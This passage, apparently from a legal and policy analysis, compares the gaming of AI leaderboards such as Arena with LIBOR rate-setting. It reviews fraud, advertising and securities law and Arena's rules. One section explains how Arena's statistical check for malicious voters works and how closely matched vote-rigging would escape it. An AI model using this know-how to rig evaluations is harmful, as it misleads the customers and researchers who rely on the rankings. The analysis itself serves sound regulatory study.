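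### How traders influenced LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association, a private trade body, published it each business day. For US dollars, 16 banks each submitted 15 figures, one for each length of loan, between 11:00 and 11:10 in the morning. For each length, an agent threw out the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the rest:

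$$\text{LIBOR} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=5}^{12} r_{(k)}$$

where the *r* terms are the 16 submissions in order of size. One estimate put the value of the contracts that depended on LIBOR at more than $300 trillion.

The association asked each bank to state the rate at which it could borrow if it sought and accepted offers of a reasonable size just before 11:00. Because the banks were not reporting actual loans, their answers required judgement. James King, Deutsche Bank's main submitter for dollars, used a spreadsheet fed with market data, adjusted it by hand and consulted five brokers, who sometimes disagreed widely. King and his supervisor, Michael Curtler, also traded derivatives whose value depended on LIBOR.

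Other traders at the bank sometimes asked the two men for a figure that would suit their positions. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders in New York, wrote to Curtler that his desk would prefer a higher one-month rate because it was due to receive payments on about $15 billion. Curtler had expected to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295%. The other seven banks in the average had all submitted 4.29%, so the published rate rose by an eighth of the change, to 4.290625%. That increase is worth about $7,800 on $15 billion over one month.

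This is a small sum for a bank, but asking for it cost nothing. Someone who manipulates a share price has to buy or sell shares and can lose money on them. A LIBOR submitter put no money at risk when he chose among several figures he could defend, and a published formula then calculated the rate from the banks' submissions.

Private testing on Arena is more like submitting a LIBOR rate than trading stock. A company that tests 27 variants can choose among 27 entries it could defend, and Arena's formula then calculates the rank from the one it chooses. The company doesn't have to trade against anybody, and the public sees only the chosen entry. A high rank also benefits the company through sales, much as a LIBOR submission benefited a bank through its derivatives.

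The comparison with Deutsche Bank is imperfect. The bank estimated its own borrowing costs, while an AI company's models are scored by thousands of voters who don't work for the company, though long answers and emoticons may easily please them. Also, every dollar the bank gained from a shifted rate came from the party on the other side of a contract. When an AI company gains from an inflated rank, rivals lose sales and customers get a worse model than they expected, but those losses can't be calculated from a contract.

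### Why the courts threw out the convictions

LIBOR manipulation led to about $8.5 billion in fines and penalties and the prosecution of more than 20 people in the United States and Britain, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2022). Courts later overturned some of the best-known convictions.

In 2018 a jury in New York convicted Connolly and Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank trader in London, of wire fraud and conspiracy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Connolly* (2022), reversed the convictions because prosecutors had not proved that any submissions were false. Prosecutors had argued that King's spreadsheet produced one true rate each day, and that the bank lied whenever it submitted a different one. But King had adjusted the figures by hand even on days when no trader asked him to. The bank also borrowed different amounts at different rates, and the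 association's instructions did not specify which rate to submit.

King, Curtler and a third cooperating witness all testified that they had known the practice was wrong, but none testified that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. The judges held that the association had asked only for a rate at which the bank could borrow, so such a rate was not false, whatever the motive for choosing it. Prosecutors also argued that each submission implied that traders had not influenced it. The judges rejected this too, because the instructions barred banks from considering one another's submissions but had no rule about their own trading positions. The association added such a rule in 2013, after the events in the case.

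The British cases failed for a different reason. Juries had convicted Tom Hayes in 2015 of conspiring to manipulate LIBOR and Carlo Palombo in 2019 of conspiring to manipulate EURIBOR, its euro counterpart. Hayes was sentenced to 14 years, reduced to 11 on appeal, and Palombo to four. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* because the trial judges had misdirected the juries. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submitted figure was legally not a genuine answer if the submitter gave any thought to commercial advantage.

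The justices held that a submission was false or misleading only if it did not represent the submitter's real opinion, and that whether it did was a question of fact for the jury. Jurors could treat a trading motive as evidence of dishonesty, but a judge could not order them to. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, so its ruling, unlike the American one, was about who decides the question rather than whether the evidence was sufficient.

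Both courts refused to treat self-interest as proof of falsity, which makes it harder to argue that a gamed rank is a false submission. Meta's entry of a tuned Maverick fell short of what Arena expected but broke no known rule. The British Bankers' Association had likewise expected banks to follow the "spirit" of its instructions, but the prosecution in New York still failed.

### Laws that protect the rate itself

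By the time Hayes went on trial, section 91 of Britain's *Financial Services Act 2012* had made it a crime to make a false or misleading statement in the course of setting a protected reference rate. The person must intend the statement to help set the rate, and must know that it is false or misleading or be reckless about it. According to the Act's official notes, motive is immaterial, so prosecutors need not show that the person wanted to make money or to induce anyone to trade. LIBOR was the first rate the government protected, as HM Treasury (2013) explained in a memorandum to Parliament.

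A leaderboard law that copied section 91 would apply to pranksters as well as companies. The problem in *Connolly* would remain, because prosecutors would still have to prove that a statement was false or misleading. A submitter who picked the most convenient figure from an honest range would probably still have a defence under the statute alone. The association's 2013 code did more to address this problem. Once the code prohibited traders from trying to influence submissions, a bank that submitted a figure could more plausibly be said to vouch for the figure's independence.

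The EU went further in Article 12 of its Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014). A person can break it by carelessly supplying a false input, and its wider ban on manipulating a rate's calculation does not mention falsity at all. The Dutch regulator AFM, in *Market manipulation*, says the regulation introduced the ban on manipulating these calculations. But the regulation writes Verstein's hardwired use into law by protecting only figures tied to financial instruments, so it does not cover a leaderboard that nobody bets on.

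The Commodity Exchange Act's ban on false market reports, an older provision of American law, could serve a similar purpose. Verstein wants the CFTC to use it against people who distort published figures without lying. Courts have been reluctant to apply it that way. In *CFTC v. Delay* (2006), cattle traders made five purchases at unusually high prices. The sales were included in a government report used to calculate an index, which determined the value of futures the traders owned. A federal judge in Nebraska found this highly suspicious but dismissed the case because the sales were real and accurately reported. The CFTC took a harder line on similar facts four years later.

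If falsity is not the test for manipulation, another test has to separate it from ordinary self-interest. Under Verstein's test, a figure is manipulated when someone supplies data in a way that the publisher would forbid or would regard as undermining its method. Applying this test is much easier than determining the true price of oil, and it would work for Arena, which has a written policy and a published formula.

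Verstein argues that following the publisher's rules is no excuse in two cases, both relevant to private testing. The first is when the publisher wants to help the manipulator. The second is when a figure is so widely used that the public has a claim on how it works. He remarks that LIBOR manipulation would hardly have been better if a footnote on the publisher's website had authorised it. Arena allowed companies to test many variants and sells evaluations to those same companies. This is a reason not to let Arena's permission settle the matter for everyone who relies on the scores, though it does not show that Arena wanted anyone to distort the ranking.

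### From trading practices to leaderboard practices

Trading law has names for several kinds of conduct that look like leaderboard gaming. Even in finance, a trader whose conduct fits one of these names is not necessarily guilty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) presents its examples of suspicious practices as indicators, and some of them may be legitimate once the trader explains the reasons.

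Votes that a company's staff or fake accounts cast for its own model resemble wash trades. They appear in the public record as the preferences of independent visitors, just as a wash trade appears in market records as a deal between strangers. But a wash trade is a sham whatever the trader thinks of the price, while an employee who votes on two anonymous answers may give an honest opinion, which is what Arena wants. The vote becomes a sham when the employee recognises the company's model, or uses software to do so, and votes for it regardless of the answers.

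A ban on voting for one's own model would also be too narrow. Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in battles between two other models. No wash trader can do anything quite like that. To cover it, a rule would have to depend on whether the voter was judging the answers at all. Nobody has shown that an AI company has rigged votes in either way.

Reciprocal voting, in which staff at two companies agree to favour each other's models, would be the counterpart of matched orders. In both, a prior agreement replaces independent judgement. Matched orders can leave both traders where they began, whereas swapping votes moves both companies up the leaderboard and pushes everyone else down. The two companies can't both climb past each other, so the agreement makes little sense if they are competing for first place. It would suit companies that lead on different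 boards, such as text and images.

Agreements also tend to leave a trail of messages, as they did among the LIBOR traders, so reciprocal voting might be easier to prove than one company's own scheme. Competition law might cover it too. In 2013 the European Commission settled with eight financial institutions for €1.7 billion over an alleged cartel in derivatives tied to interest rates. *Tail Wagging the Dog*, an article on that episode, argues that competition law is poorly suited to the manipulation of reference rates and that regulators should use rules designed for those markets.

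Testing private variants and then withdrawing them is a poor match for spoofing, though both involve entering something and taking it back. Spoofing works because other traders see the false order and react to it, but voters on Arena do not know which company's variant they are judging. A spoofer also intends from the start to cancel, while a company would gladly release whichever variant does best.

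Selective reporting is a much better match. Some publishers of oil and gas prices depend on companies to report their own trades, and companies choose which trades to report. Verstein says that companies in many markets normally report about a tenth of them. He quotes the international association of securities regulators, which accepted that companies may report "only those deals that are in their own best interests". A trader who reports every high sale and no low ones can push up a published price without making a false statement. Verstein thinks this is arguably legal at present, because the trader has no duty to report the rest.

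Even this comparison is limited. A trader's unreported sales are evidence about the same oil price, but a withdrawn variant may be a different and worse product, and a company does nothing wrong by not releasing it. The harm is that part of the winning score came from luck, and readers can't estimate how much unless they know how many variants the company tried. Requiring companies to publish that number would deal with the problem without banning the tests. It would also reduce the risk Verstein warns of, that harsh treatment of selective reporting may stop people from reporting anything. Companies are free to leave Arena, and a ranking without their models would be less useful to everyone.

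Marking the close is the obvious comparison for votes timed to a leaderboard snapshot. Verstein describes a trader who in 1999 bought 200,000 shares of a Mexican television company in the last minutes of the day, which made up 94% of all trading in the final hour. Another contract required him to buy 860,000 shares unless the price closed above five dollars. The price rose 15 cents, to just above five dollars.

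A closing price reflects the last trades, so late purchases have an outsized effect on it. An Arena score uses the model's whole voting record, so a vote cast a minute before the snapshot counts no more than one cast a week earlier. Late votes help a manipulator mainly by leaving Arena less time to find and remove them, which matters when a bet settles at noon. Where nobody has bet, the closest equivalent to a market close is the day a company announces its model, when the model has few votes and reporters copy down its score. A company that wanted to rig votes would do it then, but fake votes are equally dishonest on any other day, so a separate rule about timing adds little.

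A specially tuned entry most closely resembles a false LIBOR submission. In both cases, an interested party supplies an input, the publisher's formula turns it into a number, and the public takes that number as a fact about something else, such as the cost of borrowing or the quality of a model on sale. After *Connolly* and *Delay*, though, the tuned entry looks more like the high-priced cattle, because it is a real model that won real votes but doesn't represent what customers can get.

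The remedy is to require companies to answer specific questions that have a true or false answer, such as whether the model on the leaderboard is the one the public can obtain. A company in Meta's position would then have to disclose the difference or lie. The British Bankers' Association wrote its rules this way only after the Libor scandal, and Arena promised to revise its policy after the Maverick incident.

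Training on leaked test questions has no close counterpart among these trading practices. It could also count as a false submission, since readers take the score to show how a model handles questions it has not seen. But leaks are often accidental, as when some BIG-bench data got into OpenAI's training set. A rule based on knowledge or recklessness would not cover a developer that had no reason to suspect a leak.

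### A model prohibition

A rule drawn from these comparisons would need no separate offences for spoofing or marking the close. It would cover dishonest votes, including those between other companies' models, and require developers to disclose the facts that readers most often lack. It would take from section 91 the required state of mind and the principle that a wish for profit is irrelevant. The law professor Fletcher (2017) argues in *Benchmark Regulation* that punishing people afterwards is not enough to deal with the manipulation of reference rates, which is another reason to include a duty that applies before any manipulation occurs.

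The draft does not require proof that a score was artificial, but someone would still have to prove why a person voted. It also specifies the disclosure questions, so that an operator could not waive them for its customers. Researchers who wanted to test a live leaderboard's defences would need an exemption. The wording below is only an illustration, and no legislature or regulator has proposed it.

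> No person may cast, buy or arrange votes on a public AI leaderboard to change a model's rank rather than to record a genuine judgement of the answers shown. A developer that enters a model must state, for publication beside the score, whether the public can obtain that same model and how many variants it tested before choosing it. The developer must not knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement. A person may be liable even if no rank changed, nobody profited and no contract depended on the result.

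## The case for relying on fraud and advertising law instead

A new offence may be unnecessary if the wrong in gaming a leaderboard is that it misleads customers or investors. Fraud and advertising law already forbid companies to mislead either group. Neither relies on the idea of an artificial price, so a court doesn't have to work out what rank a model deserved. It asks what the company told people, whether it was true and whether it mattered to their decisions. An American jury has convicted a man of fraud for gaming a published ranking.

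### What the FTC can already punish

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, restated the deception test for AI companies in July 2026. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that deception is a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

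The remedies are weaker. Customers and rivals cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the claim also breaks a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds in federal court.

AI products are not exempt from fraud and advertising law. Sayyed (2026), commenting on an FTC proposal for the think tank TechFreedom, cites the agency's cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all over claims about how well AI worked. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) counts more than a dozen AI-related actions since late 2024. The IntelliVision case is the closest to a leaderboard case. The company advertised its facial recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and the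 FTC responded that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best in tests by the US standards agency, NIST. The FTC used a public ranking to disprove an advertisement, but it did not accuse anyone of gaming the ranking.

Fake votes may also break the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews, 16 CFR Part 465. The rule defines a consumer review as a real or purported consumer's evaluation of a product, published on a site for receiving and displaying such evaluations, and it includes ratings without any text (Federal Register, 2024). A vote on Arena is an evaluation, but Arena's leaderboard displays a score calculated from the votes rather than the votes themselves, so a defence lawyer could argue that nobody has published a review. No court appears to have decided this question.

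If votes do count as reviews, the rule covers a good deal of vote-rigging:

- A business may not create or sell reviews by people who do not exist. This would cover bot votes, including votes in battles between two rivals' models, because the ban is not limited to reviews of the business's own products.
- A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative.
- A manager may not ask employees to review the company's products without telling them to disclose where they work. Arena gives voters nowhere to disclose this, so a manager who urged staff to vote for the company's model would be at risk.

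The first of these bans would not cover one common form of cheating, in which an employee reads both answers and votes for the worse one out of loyalty. According to FTC staff guidance, the ban covers lies about a reviewer's experience with a product but not lies about the reviewer's opinion, and this employee has lied only about an opinion.

The rule separately bans buying or selling fake followers, likes, views and similar signs of influence on social media. That ban fits Arena poorly, because an Arena score measures how well people like a model's answers. Section 5 of the FTC Act might fill the gap. The FTC pursued Devumi, a seller of fake influence indicators, under the Act alone, five years before the rule existed (Smith and Gordon, 2019, *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges They Sold Fake Indicators*).

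A knowing violation of the Consumer Reviews Rule can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 696 fake votes moved the runner-up to first place. If each vote were a separate violation, a company could face up to $36.9 million in penalties. Enforcement has so far been modest. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* lists ten warning letters in December 2025, a settlement with a seller of height supplements for children, and a complaint in May 2026 against a home-repair firm that allegedly employed no technicians.

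The EU has banned fake consumer reviews since May 2022, through an amendment to its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Britain followed in April 2025 with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep out fakes. If votes are reviews, Arena may therefore have to police them for British users, although the FTC's rule imposes no such duty on a site that merely hosts reviews.

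### Suits by competitors

A rival that loses its place to a gamed model can sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It must show that the other company's advertising contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was material and deceived or tended to deceive buyers, and that it harmed or was likely to harm the rival. Customers cannot sue under this law. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited it to plaintiffs whose interests the statute protects, which in practice means businesses with sales or a reputation to lose (Beebe, *Trademark Law*, 2018).

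Calling a model "the best AI in the world" is ordinary boasting, which courts ignore. A claim that it scored 1,417 on Arena is a factual claim that a court can check, but the check may help the advertiser if the model did receive that score. In March 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit between two makers of fire shutters. The plaintiff said that its rival's product should never have received its safety certificate. Tushnet (2026), in *challenge to whether certification agency did its job can't be used*, reports that this could not make the word "certified" false, and Capriel (2026), in *Fire Shutter Maker Beats Rival's False Ad Suit Over Certification*, quotes the judge as calling the marketing "literally true". The same court had dismissed a similar claim in 2017. Progoff (2017), in *Competitor's Claim of False Advertising Through Use of Certification Mark Dismissed*, says the court feared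 that competitors would end up policing a third party's mark.

On that reasoning, the claim "ranked second on Arena" is true if Arena ranked the model second. A rival could not prove it false by showing that the company had privately tested 27 variants, or that Arena should not have allowed the testing.

Ambiguous wording also protects advertisers. Two bourbon companies each claimed to be the first African American-owned distiller, one because it opened its own distillery in 2020 and the other because its owners had distilled at someone else's facility two years earlier. Tushnet (2026), in *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement*, reports that the Sixth Circuit rejected a suit over these claims because the plaintiff identified neither an unambiguously false statement nor evidence that anyone was deceived. A model's name can be just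 as ambiguous when a company uses it for several versions.

Winning damages is harder still. In *CareDx v. Natera*, a dispute between two companies that sell tests for transplant patients, a jury awarded about $45 million for false advertising. The trial judge threw out the award for lack of proof that the advertisements had actually deceived anyone, and the Third Circuit upheld the judge's decision in August 2025. Tushnet writes that such damages "remain hard to prove". A court order to stop the advertisement is easier to get, but it usually comes after the launch is over.

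### Suits by investors

Investors have sued over AI claims far more often than competitors have sued over AI rankings. The consultancy CRA (2026) counted 87 securities class actions over allegedly false or misleading statements about AI between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes one accusing Apple of marketing AI features without a working prototype. The D&O Diary reports that another class action, filed in June 2026, concerns Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

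Most securities fraud cases rely on Rule 10b-5. Private investors have to prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that investors relied on the price. Proving the cause of the loss is harder, because investors usually have to show that the price fell when the truth came out. An inflated Arena rank for one free model would probably move Meta's shares very little, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

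A start-up whose business depends on its model faces more legal risk. If it cites a false rank when raising money privately, investors can point to a 2026 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the court's top judge signalled that a company that presents its AI as a working product to attract investment cannot always dismiss the claim as hype. If the start-up instead puts the false rank in the document it files to sell shares to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows buyers to sue it without proving intent. CRA found section 11 claims more often in AI cases than in other securities class actions.

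### A dean who falsified a ranking

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant, intending to defraud, used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through materially false statements. The closest precedent for a gamed ranking is *United States v. Porat* (Chung, 2023).

While Moshe Porat was dean of Temple University's business school, he and two colleagues worked out how the magazine *U.S. News* ranked business degrees and then sent it false data. They reported, for example, that every student on the online MBA had taken the GMAT, an admissions test, when far fewer had. Partly as a result, the online degree rose from ninth in 2014 to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time degree climbed from 53rd to 7th. Temple put the ranks on billboards, and enrolment in the two programmes grew from 221 to 530 in three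 years. The government estimated that the extra students paid nearly $40 million.

In January 2018, an article about the ranking mentioned the GMAT figure, and other administrators saw that it was false. *U.S. News* removed the online degree from its ranking and later placed both degrees 41st. A jury convicted Porat in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and $250,200 in fines and assessments.

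Porat argued on appeal that the students had received the education they paid for. The Third Circuit answered that the jury could treat the rank as part of what the students paid for, since Porat had told graduates that their diploma was like a share of stock. He also argued that fraud requires the person deceived to be the person who loses money, and that he had deceived *U.S. News* but taken money from students. The court held that fraud has no such requirement, and noted that he had lied to the students as well.

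The second point matters for AI leaderboards because several leading AI companies have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit. In 2023 it was the only federal appeals court that required prosecutors to show that a defendant deceived the same people who lost the money. A company there that lied only to Arena could raise a defence that failed for Porat.

Judge Krause agreed with the result but warned prosecutors against turning every business lie into a federal crime. She cited earlier decisions that a lie is not fraud if the buyer still gets exactly what they paid for. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) by holding that prosecutors need not show that the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. A few days later, the Court declined to hear Porat's case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former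 dean of Temple*, 2025).

Courts upheld Porat's conviction but reversed those of the LIBOR traders in *Connolly*, and the difference lies mostly in whether the data were false. A student either took the GMAT or didn't, whereas Deutsche Bank could have borrowed at several rates. A company that tests many variants on Arena sends it no false figures, but one that manufactured votes and then advertised its rank to paying customers would be much closer to Porat's case.

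### Settlements over rigged hardware tests

Makers of phones and computer chips faced similar accusations long before AI companies did. In 2013 testers found code in Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone that recognised popular speed tests. When one was running, the phone raised its clock speed from 480 to 532 megahertz, about 11%, according to 9to5Google's *Samsung will have to pay Galaxy S4 owners $10* (2019). An owner, Daniel Norcia, brought a class action in California in 2014. Samsung argued that it had to tell the public only about security problems and data breaches.

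In 2019, Samsung settled a lawsuit over Galaxy S4 benchmark cheating for a reported $13.4 million, but $10.6 million of that was the value put on a court-ordered promise about its future conduct, according to Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019). Digital Trends reports that the promise ran only until 2024 and that Samsung admitted no wrongdoing. The remaining $2.8 million went to a fund for about 10 million American buyers, or 28 cents each if all of them had claimed.

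In the suit against Intel, buyers alleged that the company had secretly written new speed tests that favoured its Pentium 4 chip and released them as the work of an "independent third-party", in the words of Truth in Advertising's *Pentium 4 Processor*. In 2014 Intel agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer and, according to Gibbs Law Group's *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, to donate $4 million in money or equipment for education. Intel and its co-defendant Hewlett-Packard admitted nothing and maintained that the tests were fair, The Register (2014) reported. Today the FTC's reviews rule bans a business from passing off an organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews or opinions. The rule would cover conduct close to what the buyers alleged, but probably not OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, because paying for a test is not the same as controlling the group that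 runs it.

Both cases ended without a court deciding whether rigging a test deceives buyers. But they show that consumers can reach a settlement on such a claim, though it took five years against Samsung and longer against Intel.

No lawsuit or regulatory action over a gamed AI leaderboard or benchmark appears to have become public by early December 2026. In the nearest private dispute, Doximity accuses OpenEvidence, another seller of medical chatbots, of promoting itself with false claims. Van Alstin's account, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*, mentions no leaderboard.

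### Advertising a rank that another version earned

Suppose a lab advertises that "Model X ranks second on Arena", but an unreleased version tuned for conversation earned that rank, and the version on sale would rank 35th. Meta's launch of Llama 4 was similar, except that Meta disclosed part of the difference between the versions.

The statement is false if buyers understand "Model X" to mean the model they can buy, as most probably would. The FTC would look at the overall impression the statement makes on a reasonable reader. A rival suing under the Lanham Act would prefer to show that the statement was false on its face, and the lab would reply, like the bourbon distiller, that the words had a second, true meaning. The rival would then need evidence, usually a survey, that buyers understood the words in the false sense.

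Materiality should be easy to prove. The lab advertised the rank because it expected the rank to sell the model, and a fall from second to 35th is large enough to change a buyer's mind. A lab that exaggerated a lead of two or three points would have a better defence.

Whether a case requires proof of reliance depends on who brings it. The FTC does not have to show that any buyer believed the advertisement, and prosecutors do not have to show that a fraud succeeded. Customers suing for themselves, often under state consumer law, usually have to show that the claim influenced them. Competitors may also have trouble meeting this requirement. Tushnet (2026) describes a dispute between the mattress companies Eight Sleep and Orion in which a judge found California law unsettled on whether a company can sue over advertisements that fooled only its rival's customers.

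Harm is harder to prove when the model is free. Someone who pays for access to Model X has lost money, and after *Kousisis* the lab could not escape a fraud charge just because the model works. A developer who downloads it for free has lost only time and computing costs, none of which went to the lab, so prosecutors would struggle to show that the lab sought the developer's money. A competitor would have to prove that buyers left it because of Model X's rank, when they had dozens of other models to choose from.

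The lab might add a footnote saying that it tested a version "optimized for conversation". Sherwood News' *Meta scrambling to defend its AI after Llama 4 benchmark bungle* describes a similar note under Meta's chart. Such a footnote would give the lab evidence that it was not hiding anything, which would make intent much harder to prove. It would also make the advertisement look incomplete rather than false. But many readers would never read the footnote, and it does not tell those who do that the ranked version is unavailable.

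The FTC's staff guidance on company-run review sites suggests how the agency might respond. A false express claim of independence "can't be cured" by a disclosure that contradicts it, but a disclosure might cure a false impression that the site only implies, depending on the overall effect. So if the lab had written "the model you can download today ranks second", a footnote contradicting the claim would not have cured it. If the lab had only implied this, the disclosure would have had to be prominent enough to correct the impression.

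| Law | No disclosure | Footnote: "optimized for conversation" | Main text: "this version is not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Probably deceptive | Possibly deceptive | Probably lawful |
| Lanham Act | Strong claim for an order to stop; damages doubtful | Rival needs proof that buyers were misled | Weak claim |
| Wire fraud | Possible if the lab knew and sold access | Intent hard to prove | No case |
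| Securities fraud | Depends on whether the rank affected investors | Weaker, for the same reason | No case |

### Conduct that these laws miss

A company can benefit from a gamed rank without advertising it. If the company created fake votes, the reviews rule might still apply. But if it only tested many variants and released the one that happened to score highest, it has made no false statement. The FTC could call its silence a misleading omission, but it would have to show that reasonable buyers assume a score comes from a single attempt, and most buyers have probably never thought about it.

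These laws also miss some outsiders. The FTC's staff say that ordinary consumers cannot be liable for what they say in reviews, and a prankster or loyal fan who rigs votes sells nothing, though someone who sold fake votes would count as a business. A bettor who rigged votes to win money from other bettors might commit wire fraud even if a court decided that the bet was not a swap, so wire fraud law could supplement Rule 180.1. In the Ninth Circuit, however, the bettor could argue that the votes deceived Arena, while the money came from the other bettors.

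Many of Arena's readers are businesses, which often test a model on their own work before buying it. A developer who did that and still chose Model X would find it hard to show that the rank caused the choice. Tushnet's *damages requirement trips up another false advertising case with sophisticated customers* describes a suit in which Agilent accused Axion of overstating how accurately its laboratory instrument measured tumour cells. Axion won even though the court assumed that its statements might be literally false, because a plaintiff seeking damages must prove more than a false statement. Consumer remedies may also exclude business buyers. Intel's $15 payment was available only to people who had bought their computer for "personal, family or household use".

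## The case for leaving it to leaderboard operators

A company that tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the luckiest score hasn't lied, so fraud law rarely applies. Arena can respond without accusing the company of anything, by changing how it counts votes or which models it lists. It can also act within days, whereas the suit over Samsung's speed tests took five years. On this view, better rules and statistics would work better than liability because they remove the benefit of gaming, whatever the motive.

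### Keeping out fake votes

Before outside researchers tested it, Arena had Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast a user could vote, and a check for malicious users, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* by Huang and colleagues. Working with the researchers led Arena to add reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for telling people from bots, and to begin introducing a login.

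According to the policy that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May 2025, reCAPTCHA ran on every chat and vote, but the login was still only planned and would be optional. Arena also limited daily votes from each internet address, thinned out overused prompts and delayed leaderboard updates so that staff could deal with problems by hand. Its 2026 policies no longer list any safeguards. Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but outsiders can't tell which of these defences still run.

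The check for malicious users compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues, who designed it, give every vote a p-value, which is small when few earlier voters made the same choice. They then combine a user's *n* p-values into one number:

$$M = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A large *M* means the user votes differently from other people. Suppose someone votes five times for weak models that only a tenth of earlier voters preferred. *M* is then 23.0. An ordinary user would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time, so the check flags the account. In a small trial, the method caught up to 90% of abnormal users, but it also flagged 30% to 40% of normal ones.

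The check is much weaker when models are closely matched. If half of earlier voters made the same choice, each p-value is about 0.5, and 20 such votes give an *M* of 27.7, far below the threshold of 55.8. Someone voting to move the runner-up past an equally good leader would therefore look normal. Votes for the runner-up against weaker models would look even more normal, since most people prefer it anyway.

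To catch that person, Arena would have to find links between accounts, such as shared networks or synchronised activity, which Castle recommends platforms look for. Castle also notes that Arena helps attackers by revealing both models' names after each vote. In an informal test, Castle's writer repeatedly asked similar questions and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to open in the same way.

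### What Arena's rules now require

Arena's March 2024 policy restricted the leaderboard to models that third parties could use through downloadable weights, a public programming interface (API), or a service such as a chatbot (LMSYS, 2024). Meta's experimental Maverick apparently met none of these conditions, so Arena arguably broke its own rule by listing it. The rule governed what Arena would list and placed no clear duty on Meta.

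In May 2025, seven weeks after that episode, Arena published the revised policy it had promised. The policy openly allowed companies to test several variants but did not explicitly require that a developer's tested and released models match. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, includes this requirement, as does its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

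| Subject | Policy of May 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Several allowed, if Arena has capacity | The same |
| Votes before listing | 3,000, or fewer if the rank is already clear | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Scores from private tests | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models were tested in parallel | "Preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes, however many were tested |
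| Match with the released model | No explicit rule for a developer's own models | Written confirmation, but only for early releases on Arena |
| How often a model appears | More often for new models and the top ten | Typically equal, with adjustments |
| Retiring a model | After 3,000 votes, if newer or better models meet set conditions | At Arena's discretion, with examples of reasons |
| List of retired models | Public from June 2025 | Public |

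A company that opens a model to Arena's users up to two weeks before its general release, and wants a score straight away, must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. A false confirmation would also be a clear factual statement, which prosecutors lacked in the LIBOR case against Connolly.

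A company that tests a model privately and then releases it in the ordinary way does not have to confirm anything. The later rules close some other gaps. The April 2026 text let developers choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, but the current text no longer does. A launched model's API must also stay available for at least 30 days.

Arena's rules now protect against lucky scores better in some ways and worse in others. Every privately tested model now carries a warning label, even if its company tested only a few variants. But Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. At that point, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average, compared with 15.5 points at 2,000 votes. The policy also no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs before its label is removed. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to cap the number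 of variants and publish all their scores, and it has done neither.

### When entering a model twice pays

A company can also exploit luck in public, by listing two nearly identical models and advertising whichever ranks higher. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when this benefits the company. The analysis leaves out private testing and assumes conditions that favour Arena's present method: all votes are honest, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and every pair of models receives the same number of votes, *s*. It also assumes that a company wants to come first on one or more boards, such as the board for all models or a board for open ones.

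An extra copy of a model has two effects. It gives the company another chance to score well through luck in the voting, which can only help. It also adds a competitor that every other model must face, which can help or hurt. Hays and colleagues prove that the second effect becomes small when the board has many models and each pair has many votes. The extra copy then helps the company overall, provided that both the copied model and other companies' models have a real chance of coming first on a board the company cares about.

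If *n* companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/*n* chance of first place. If one of them enters *k* copies, its chance becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

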